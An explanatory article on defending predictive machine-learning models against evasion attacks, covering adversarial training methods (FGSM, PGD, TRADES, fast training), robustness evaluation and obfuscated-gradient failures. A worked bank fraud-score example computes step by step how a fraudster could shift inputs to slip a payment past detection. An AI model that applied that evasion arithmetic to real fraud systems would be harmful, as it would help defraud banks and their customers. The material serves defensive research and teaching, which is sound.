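# Adversarial training, invariance tests and directional expectation tests as defences for machine-learning models

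## Attacks on predictive models and the three defences

Adversarial training, invariance tests and directional expectation tests are three controls for machine-learning models that face hostile inputs. A control is any measure that lowers a risk by preventing an attack, detecting it or limiting its effect. These three apply mainly to predictive models, which take in a description of something and return a class or a score. For example, a spam filter classifies emails, a fraud model scores card payments, a malware detector sorts files into harmful and harmless, and a car's vision software decides whether a red octagon is a stop sign. Some people call these traditional models, to distinguish them from generative models, which produce text or images. Predictive models still account for most industrial uses of AI, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025),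 a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A training algorithm fits the rules of a predictive model to labelled examples. The model tends to do well on inputs that resemble those examples, so spammers and fraudsters have a strong incentive to send inputs that don't.

Take a bank that scores each payment with the formula

s = 2a − b + 0.5c + 0.3d

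and flags the payment as suspected fraud when s is above 0. Here a is the unusual size of the payment, b is the age of the account and c is the number of new payees, all rescaled to comparable units. The last input, d, is a code for the brand of the customer's device and takes the value −1, 0 or 1. An unusually large payment and a crop of new payees push the score up, and an old account pulls it down, which is sensible. The brand of someone's phone ought not to matter. It carries a weight of 0.3 all the same, the sort of fault a model can pick up when fraud in its training data happened to be commoner among one brand's users.

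A payment with a = 0.4, b = 0.1, c = 0.2 and d = 0 scores 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8, so the bank flags it. Real fraud models have many more inputs and are rarely this simple, but the attacker's calculations here are short enough to do by hand.

### The kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether they happen during training or use, and by whether the attacker wants to cause wrong outputs, make the system too unreliable to use, or obtain confidential information.

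In an evasion attack, which happens while a model is in use, the attacker changes an input so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a fraudster might split one large transfer into several smaller ones to lower the fraud score. The altered input is an adversarial example if its true label stays the same, as it does here because the money is still stolen.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds bad examples to the training data or alters existing ones, and the model learns incorrect patterns from them. In one early case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, attackers added long runs of words from legitimate mail to spam, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail as well.

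A backdoor is a special case of poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger, perhaps a small patch in the corner of an image, to some training examples and gives them a label he chooses. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, write that ordinary poisoning is meant to degrade the model's performance, whereas a backdoor is meant to leave the model working normally until an input contains the trigger.

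The remaining two attacks steal information. Model extraction means querying a model to work out its parameters or design, and membership inference means finding out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.

The three defences deal with evasion. They do not clean a training set or stop a model from revealing confidential information. Extraction is indirectly relevant to evasion, because a stolen copy of a model gives attackers a convenient way to test evasion attacks.

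Vassilev and colleagues describe some cases of evasion outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures in order to claim unemployment benefits. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. This is some evidence that real attackers use cruder methods than academic ones, but the sample was skewed because it excluded attacks that made the detector confidently wrong. The famous road-sign attack, in which black and white stickers on signs misled a classifier, was a demonstration by researchers.

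### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Many attacks fall in between and are called grey-box. For example, the attacker may know the type of model but not its weights.

White-box tests measure how well a model withstands the strongest attacker, even though few fraudsters have a copy of the bank's model. Vassilev and colleagues class adaptive attacks as white-box, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the model's defence.

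A white-box attacker can read the fraud score's weights and see that lowering a by some amount helps him twice as much as raising b by the same amount. A black-box attacker has to experiment. If the bank displayed the score, he would need five payments to recover the formula, one as a baseline and one for each of the four inputs. If he sees only whether a payment goes through, he needs more. Neural networks have far more parameters, but an attacker does not need to recover them all to find one input that works. Recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

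An attacker can also avoid the queries by training a substitute model on similar data, using full knowledge of that model to create adversarial examples, and sending them to the real target. The examples often work there too, a property researchers call transferability.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object that the term "black-box" can suggest an attacker who knows nothing about the model. The attacker knows what the model is for and needs at least a rough idea of which features it uses. For example, adding code that never runs to a virus will not fool a detector that monitors what programs do when they run.

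### What the attacker may change

A claim that a model is robust should specify which changes it is robust to. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines these changes with a perturbation set S, which contains every change the attacker is assumed to be able to make. Given an input x, the attacker can choose any change δ in S and submit x + δ instead. S usually contains every change up to a maximum size ε, called the budget, which is measured using a chosen distance metric.

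Two distances do most of the work. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

For images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain the ℓ∞ budget as an allowance per pixel: every pixel may move by up to ε, and there is no limit on how many do. The ℓ2 distance adds the changes up, so it can stay small when a great many pixels each move a little. (They also use a third distance, ℓ0, which simply counts the altered pixels.)

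Whether an attack is allowed can depend on the choice of distance. Suppose the fraudster changes the sample payment by lowering a from 0.4 to 0.2, raising b from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowering c from 0.2 to 0. The score drops to 0.1. He could reach the same score by cutting a from 0.4 to 0.05 and leaving b and c alone. Both attacks have an ℓ2 size of about 0.35. Their ℓ∞ sizes are 0.2 and 0.35, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 permits only the first.

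Attacks on images use a small budget so that a person does not notice the change, or at least still sees the same object. Carlini and Wagner could make one large image classifier misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see. But they state that none of the three distances perfectly measures how similar two images look to a human.

The size of the change matters less outside images. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro point out that an attacker who alters software or network traffic may not need to keep the change small, but the altered object has to obey other constraints. Malware, for example, must still run and do harm. A fraudster is in a similar position, because he can make a payment smaller in seconds and switch phones with almost no effort, but he cannot make an account older at will. A ball of radius ε around the payment does not reflect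 these differences. It is a convenient assumption about the attacker, and any robustness figure measured with it depends on that assumption.

An attacker who wants to succeed will use the whole budget to get an input misclassified with high confidence, because an input that only just crosses the decision boundary fails as soon as the defender moves the threshold a little. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that a sensible attacker will necessarily look for the smallest change that works. They therefore recommend plotting a model's accuracy against a growing budget. At a budget of zero, the curve gives clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. At larger budgets it gives robust accuracy, the share that the model still gets right under a stated attack and budget, which can fall faster for a model with higher clean accuracy.

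### From spam filters to neural networks

Many papers date the subject from the discovery, in 2013, that small changes to an image can fool a neural network. Biggio and Roli put the start at 2004, with spam. (Vassilev and colleagues go further back, and cite theoretical work of 1988.)

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, who incurs a penalty for each change to a message. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, then the standard choice, which adds up the evidence from individual words. On a collection with 481 spam messages, it missed 94. They then let a simulated spammer with perfect knowledge of the filter add up to 20 words to each message, choosing those most typical of legitimate mail. The filter missed all 481. A second filter, designed to account for this strategy, missed only 93,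 but it was given the spammer's penalties and aims, which would have to be guessed in practice. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge and gave efficient methods for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, which they tested on spam data.

These were linear models, like the fraud score, and for a time it seemed that more complicated ones might be safer. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 PDF malware detector whose designers tested a nonlinear version with an attack suited to linear models. Only 0.025% of malicious files got past it, which the designers mistakenly credited to the nonlinearity.

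Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described a better attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. It follows the gradient, the direction in which the model's score changes fastest, and takes small steps that lower the score until the budget runs out. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights, which is (2, −1, 0.5, 0.3) in the bank's case. They tested the attack on detectors that count keywords in PDF files. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, so the attacker could only add objects. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who had to train a substitute model on just 100 files did only slightly worse than one who knew everything about the detector.

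Neural networks at first seemed much more robust in these tests, but only because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the attack could not use the gradient to choose how to change a file. The attack worked when the researchers added a term that drew each file towards the legitimate ones.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change, in ℓ2 distance, that would switch an image from one label to another. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected visible alterations to the object or its background. Instead, the changes were almost too faint to see, and they found one for every sample they tried, on every network. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

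In one comparison on handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the model still labelled about half of them correctly. Inputs that a model gets wrong can therefore be very close to ordinary ones and still be hard to find by chance. The adversarial examples also caused errors in networks they were not made for, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

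*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published the following year, noted that linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks, as the spam researchers had already seen. Theorists are still working out how widespread the problem is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses the question for one common family of image models.

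### The three controls

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered by an attack, with their correct labels. The bank would alter known frauds to score as low as possible, within some budget for the changes, and train the model to flag the altered versions too. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have withstood strong attacks, and add that the model usually loses some accuracy on clean data.

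An invariance test checks that a model's output stays the same, within a stated tolerance, after an input change that should not matter. For the fraud score s, the obvious test is to change only the device brand and see whether s changes.

In a directional expectation test, the tester changes an input in a way that should affect the model's output, then checks that the output moves in the expected direction, or at least not in the wrong one. For example, if a payment becomes more unusual in size and nothing else about it changes, its fraud score should not fall. Invariance tests and directional expectation tests both produce a failure rate, the share of test cases in which the expected behaviour does not occur.

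Adversarial training changes the model's weights, so a fraudster who tries last month's trick gets a different score. The tests only reveal faults in the model. If the device-brand test fails, the bank learns that there is a problem, but the weight of 0.3 remains, and a fraudster can exploit it until someone drops the input or retrains the model. Adversarial training may not remove that weight either. If the bank trains only against small shifts in a, b and c, the training never alters the device code.

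## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that give the right answers on the training examples as they stand. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give the right answers after an attacker has altered each example. Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as one formula, and most later work starts from it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The attacker changes the input x by some δ from the perturbation set S. The correct label is y, and f is the model, with weights θ. The loss L is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. "Max over δ in S" means that the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most. E is the average over the inputs the model will receive, which in practice is taken over the training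 set. "Min over θ" means that the trainer picks the weights that make this average as low as possible.

The attacker chooses δ after the trainer has fixed the weights, so the formula assumes a white-box attacker. This kind of worst-case planning is much older than neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

If the loss is small for every change in S, no allowed attack fools the model. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so trainers use an attack that finds a high-loss change, which they hope is close to the worst one. If the attack misses worse changes, the trained model may still be vulnerable to them.

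### One training step

A single step of adversarial training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training examples, perhaps 128 images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search, for each example, for the change that raises the loss most.
3. Project any change that exceeds the budget back into it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means cutting each entry of δ off at −ε or ε.
4. Compute the loss on the altered examples, using their original labels.
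5. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss.

Attacks with several steps alternate between steps 2 and 3. The search starts again with each new batch because the weights have changed, and the previous worst change may no longer be the worst. A bank that only added old attacks to its training data would have a weaker defence, since the model could learn to handle those attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

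In step 5, the trainer treats δ as fixed while changing θ, even though the worst δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. The update that lowers the loss at the worst δ then also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. In their training runs, the loss on attacked images fell steadily, as it should if the method works.

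### Searching for the worst change

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry for each pixel or feature, and an entry is positive if raising that feature raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every feature moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack takes one gradient computation.

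For a linear model like the bank's, FGSM finds the exact maximum. For a neural network, it approximates the maximum, and the approximation is good when the loss is nearly linear within the budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits, weighting the clean and FGSM losses equally. Its error rate on FGSM images was 17.9%, against 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error rate stayed above 86%. Random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel out, while the changes in an attack all push the same way. Adversarial training therefore needs the search for an attack, and random noise is a poor substitute.

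Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection back into the budget. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. It is called projected gradient descent, even though it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255. Seven steps can cover a distance of 14, which leaves room for the attack to change direction but means the projection is needed to keep it within the budget.

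Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD gets to the true maximum by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well for the budget they tested, though there could still be rare changes that raise the loss much more and that a gradient-based search would miss.

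FGSM was too weak for training at the same budget. A large network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images correctly, compared with 90.3% of clean images and 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones. It had overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. PGD training avoided this failure and became the standard method, but it requires a large model. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

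### The fraud score worked through

The bank's formula is s = 2a − b + 0.5c + 0.3d, and the sample payment has a = 0.4, b = 0.1, c = 0.2 and d = 0, for a score of 0.8. Suppose the fraudster can shift a, b and c by up to ε each but cannot change d. The payment is fraudulent, so the loss goes up when the score goes down. FGSM tells him to lower a, raise b and lower c, each by the full ε, which changes the score by

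−2ε − ε − 0.5ε = −3.5ε

At ε = 0.2, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and the bank still flags the payment. At ε = 0.25, it falls by 0.875 to −0.075, and the bank no longer flags it. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.8 / 3.5, or about 0.23.

PGD reaches the same result in more steps. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, starting from the original payment, the score drops from 0.8 to 0.45 and then to 0.1. A third step would shift each input by 0.3 in total, and the projection would reduce each shift to 0.2. A realistic attack must also keep each input within its valid range. For example, at ε = 0.25 the attack lowers c to −0.05. If c cannot be negative, the score ends at −0.05 instead of −0.075, and the payment still escapes detection.

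The usual loss for a score like this is the logistic loss, which for a fraudulent payment is

L = log(1 + e⁻ˢ)

It is 0.371 for the original payment and 0.644 for the payment attacked at ε = 0.2. Ordinary training lowers the first number and adversarial training lowers the second. The two lead to different weights, as one update shows. In each case the weight on a feature moves by the feature's value times 1/(1 + eˢ), which is 0.310 for the original payment and 0.475 for the attacked one. (This assumes a learning rate of 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple.)

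| | Before | After a step on the original payment | After a step on the attacked payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a | 2 | 2.124 | 2.095 |
| Weight on b | −1 | −0.969 | −0.858 |
| Weight on c | 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.5 |
| Weight on d | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fall in score per unit of ε | 3.5 | 3.66 | 3.45 |
| Worst score at ε = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.134 | 0.162 |

Both steps raise the payment's fraud score. The ordinary step also increases the total size of the weights that the fraudster can exploit, from 3.5 to 3.66, so each unit of his budget can lower the score further. The adversarial step reduces that total to 3.45. Most of the reduction is in the weight on b, account age, because the attacked payment appears to come from an older account but is still fraud. The weight on d stays the same because d is 0 in this payment and the attack doesn't change it.

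Since the worst change to a linear model is known in advance, the attacked loss has a closed form. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it for logistic regression, and for a fraudulent payment here it is

L = log(1 + exp(ε(|w_a| + |w_b| + |w_c|) − s))

where w_a is the weight on a, and so on. The sum of the weights' sizes looks like the penalty in L1 regularisation, a common technique that discourages large weights by adding their total size to the loss. The difference is that in adversarial training the sum sits inside the logarithm, so its pull fades once the model is confidently right. For a payment with a score of 5, the attack at ε = 0.2 lowers the score to 4.3, and the multiplier in the update is about 0.013 instead of 0.475. The training spends its effort on payments that an attack could plausibly get past the bank.

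Adversarial training can do only so much for a linear score. If the bank doubles every weight, it doubles both the scores and the amount an attack can change them, so the same payments escape. Training can only shift weight between features. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training example and still give different examples different outputs. A neural network with enough units can, which is one reason adversarial training can help neural networks more.

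### TRADES

Plain adversarial training trains the model only on attacked inputs. The trainer can control how much clean accuracy is lost only by changing the perturbation budget.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that an attacked input can come out wrong for two reasons. The model may have been wrong before the attack, or it may have been right but too close to a decision boundary:

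robust error = natural error + boundary error

The classifier with the best accuracy on clean inputs can have the worst accuracy under attack. In one example, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every time the number rises by ε. A classifier that follows this rule makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε can move any of them across a boundary, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a lower robust error, 50%, because it ignores the input and is wrong half the time with or without an attacker.

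Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where x′ ranges over all inputs within ε of x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second compares the model's output on the attacked input with its output on the clean one, and the true label plays no part in it. The factor 1/λ, which later papers often write as β, sets the price of inconsistency.

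For the sample payment at ε = 0.2, the model's probability of fraud drops from 0.69 to 0.52 under attack. Implementations usually measure this gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is 0.056. With 1/λ = 1, the total loss is 0.371 + 0.056 = 0.427, and most of it comes from the clean term. With 1/λ = 6, a value that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, the total is 0.371 + 0.338 = 0.709, and the two terms contribute about equally.

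TRADES starts the attack from x plus a tiny amount of random noise. At x′ = x the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so a search that began there would never move.

On CIFAR-10, increasing 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 27% to 51% and lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 82%, so the setting trades clean accuracy for robustness as intended. Zhang and colleagues used the method to win a 2018 competition on robust image models, which had about 2,000 submissions.

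TRADES treats every training example alike. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Alignment* that attacking all examples equally hard is a mistake. They identified the images for which an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could change the predicted label, and weakened the training attacks on those images only. Robustness hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved. When they weakened the attacks on the other images instead, much of the robustness disappeared. Their explanation is that full-strength attacks on borderline images complicate the decision boundary without teaching the model anything it can reuse. The full method also adds a loss term that encourages consistency between altered copies of the same image, so its gains do not come from the smaller budgets alone.

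### Robust overfitting and extra data

Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that continuing adversarial training past a certain point makes a model worse at resisting attacks on new images. The loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises, which is called robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, training for longer than necessary tends to do little harm.

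The remedy is to stop training early. The trainer sets some data aside, attacks it after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and keeps the version of the model that does best on it. For a CIFAR-10 model with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, this reduced the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping could match the newer methods of the time, so some of those methods' apparent progress might have come from stopping at a better moment. The data set aside has to be attacked because error on clean data can level off too soon. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this in 2014, when their error on clean validation images had levelled off but their error on attacked ones was still changing.

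Averaging the model's weights over the course of training also improves robustness and adds almost no computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports benchmark results in which averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5%.

A more direct way to reduce overfitting is to add training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and an adversarially trained model goes through them many times. Researchers now use image generators to produce millions of new images in the same ten classes and train on attacked versions of those. Earlier work had used up to 50 million generated images, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who used 300 million for their best model.

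They also varied the quality of the images, measured by how closely the generated collection resembled the real one. Better images gave a lower loss for the same amount of computing. With the poorest generator, extra computing was best used mainly for a larger model, while with a good one it was best to increase the model and the dataset at roughly the same rate. This makes sense, since a model learns little about real images from an extra million bad ones.

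Their recipe combines a 10-step PGD attack, the TRADES loss with β = 5, weight averaging and generated data, and is a fair example of how these methods are used together in practice. It needs a generator that already produces convincing examples, which is easy to find for small photographs but may not be for other kinds of input.

### What the training costs

Each attack step needs one gradient pass through the model, and the weight update needs another. Training with a K-step attack therefore takes about K + 1 passes per batch, compared with one for ordinary training. With the 7-step attack used by Mądry and colleagues, training takes about eight times as much computation.

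Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed three methods on CIFAR-10 with the same graphics card and training speed-ups. The table gives the time each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with 7 steps | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |
| "Free" training, 8 repeats of each batch | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
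| One step from a random start | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |

The seconds per epoch fit the rule well. "Free" training, an earlier method by Shafahi and colleagues, gets the gradients for the attack and for the weights from the same pass, so its 13.1 seconds is the time for a single pass. One-step training takes about twice as long, and 7-step PGD takes exactly eight times as long. But free training needs so many more epochs that it is no faster than PGD overall.

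The rule slightly overstates the compute needed in some implementations, because an attack step needs gradients only for the input and can skip those for the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes 9 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Training their best model to sort tiny images into ten classes took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

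Most of the training time that Wong and colleagues saved came from changes other than the weaker attack. The original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on their hardware, with a different network. Ordinary engineering, such as a better learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic, accounted for much of the drop to 17.5 minutes. Switching to a single-step attack then cut the time by a further factor of about three.

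### Fast training and catastrophic overfitting

It was surprising that one-step training worked at all, given that FGSM-trained networks had scored 0% against PGD. Wong and colleagues made a small change. Instead of starting the FGSM step from the original image, they started it from a random point within the budget:

δ = random point in [−ε, ε], then δ = clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

In the CIFAR-10 tests, starting the training attack from the original image produced a model with 0.00% accuracy against a strong PGD attack, while starting from a random point raised accuracy to 44.01%. A slightly longer step of α = 1.25ε raised it further to 46.06%. A step of 2ε, which always pushes the change to the edge of the budget, reduced it to 0.00%.

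Adversarial training with a one-step attack can fail through catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy against PGD rises normally for a while, then falls to almost zero, often within one epoch. The model still resists the one-step attack used in training, so the failure doesn't show in the training loss. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this with robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

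Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, offered a different explanation. A random start makes the final change smaller on average (with a step of size ε, the typical pixel moves by three quarters of ε), and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If they are right, a random start should fail at larger budgets. It does at ε = 16/255, where one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for 10-step PGD training. It can also fail when training runs longer. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that the random start only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

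One explanation for the collapse comes from *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), which attacked a collapsed model with FGSM at a range of sizes. The model, trained at ε = 8/255, did well against changes of 6/255 but badly against changes of 2/255, which should be easier. It had learned to classify inputs correctly at the distance where training attacks land, but got inputs closer to the original wrong. PGD takes smaller steps and finds those inputs. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoor, with the one-step attack acting as a trigger the model has learned to recognise. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, sees a link to robust overfitting, because in both cases the network memorises particular training patterns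 too closely.

Pan tracked the collapse more finely by saving the model every 100 batches. Between two snapshots, accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average to the collapsed version. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, but the model lost at least about 70% of its robustness. Because the training loss is nearly flat in the direction that destroys robustness, minimising it doesn't move the weights back.

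### Cheaper training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to prevent the collapse without losing the speed of one-step training. Teymourian and colleagues, for example, look for early signs of collapse by comparing two gradients that one-step training already computes, one at the starting point of the attack and one at its end. The gradients agree as long as the loss is nearly linear between the two points. In one run, the agreement began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. Their training method, SORA, uses a similar signal to shorten the attack step whenever the loss starts to curve. It also picks a random step length for each pixel so that the model cannot fit itself to one distance.

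SORA's advantage is largest on data where earlier fast methods fail. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it reached 35.5% robust accuracy, while two well-known fast methods reached 1.9%. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class selection of larger photographs, where SORA reached 18.6% and the other two reached 15.5% and 17.2%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere. The older methods had looked reliable because researchers tested them mostly on the same few datasets.

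Pan's remedy lets the collapse begin and then undoes it. The training keeps a running average of the weights, which changes slowly and stays robust while the current weights drift. If robust accuracy on validation data falls more than 8 points below its best value, the program resets the weights to the average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset, and none of four did with it. Training took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the most robust of the fast methods that need only two passes per batch. Robust accuracy was level with that of PGD training with weight averaging.

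With only four runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The result also depends on when the reset happens. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the average itself had deteriorated, and the model finished with 7.94% robust accuracy instead of 50.61%. Another run, without the guard, collapsed even though its validation score stayed high throughout, so a guard based on that score would have missed the collapse. A trainer who uses a one-step method therefore still needs to test the finished model with a strong multi-step attack, which takes little compute compared with training.

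## How much robustness adversarial training gives, and what it costs in accuracy

An ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets about 95% of test images right, and a strong attack at ε = 8/255 reduces that to zero. The best adversarially trained model gets about 94% right without an attack and 74% right under one. The 74% is less certain than the 94%, because it depends on how strong the attack was.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

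Since nobody can check every change within the budget, researchers run an attack and measure the fraction of inputs on which it fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this fraction is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since the attack may have missed a change that works. A better attack can later lower the figure but can't raise it, because one successful change is enough to show that an input is unsafe.

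A model's measured robustness can depend a good deal on the attack used to test it. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration on 50 images. The model's robust accuracy was 58% under ordinary PGD and 52% under two improved versions of PGD, which found errors on three more images. Rice and colleagues reported 58% robust accuracy for one of their CIFAR-10 models in 2020, but a stronger attack later reduced that figure to 53.42%.

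A proof can give a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy. For one small CIFAR-10 network, a proof guarantees correct classification of 32.24% of the test images under attack, and the network still classifies 32.64% correctly under the strongest attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But that network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The most robust large networks have only the upper bound that attacks provide.

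### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can make them fail by making the gradient useless. If the bank rounds a, b and c to the nearest 0.1 before it computes the fraud score, a tiny change to an input usually doesn't change the score. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attack such as FGSM has no direction to move in, and the bank's test finds no successful attacks. But a fraudster who ignores the rounding and follows the old formula can lower a from 0.4 to 0.1, raise b from 0.1 to 0.4 and lower c from 0.2 to 0. The score then falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and the payment goes through.

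In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. One of their techniques runs the real model forwards but, when computing the gradient, replaces the part that obscures it with a smooth approximation. Against defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs. Adversarial training did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it held up against their attacks.

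After this, researchers expected anyone who proposed a defence to test it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 of the published defences they examined, although the designers had tried to test them this way. A designer who hopes a defence works may stop looking for successful attacks once a few have failed. Wang and colleagues list distillation, input denoising, randomisation and "feature squeezing" (reducing the detail in an input) among the ideas that looked promising, and note that most such techniques later failed against adaptive attacks.

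### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make robustness tests depend less on the designer's effort. It runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Some are improved versions of PGD. Another, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so hiding them does not stop it. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, which makes it harder to run a weak test by accident.

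RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to published models. Croce and colleagues accept only models that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. In their view, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much real robustness. Four of the CIFAR-10 entries, all from 2019 or 2020, meet the rules but still have robust accuracies below 2%. One of them, from a leading conference, classifies 93.79% of clean images correctly but only 0.26% of attacked ones.

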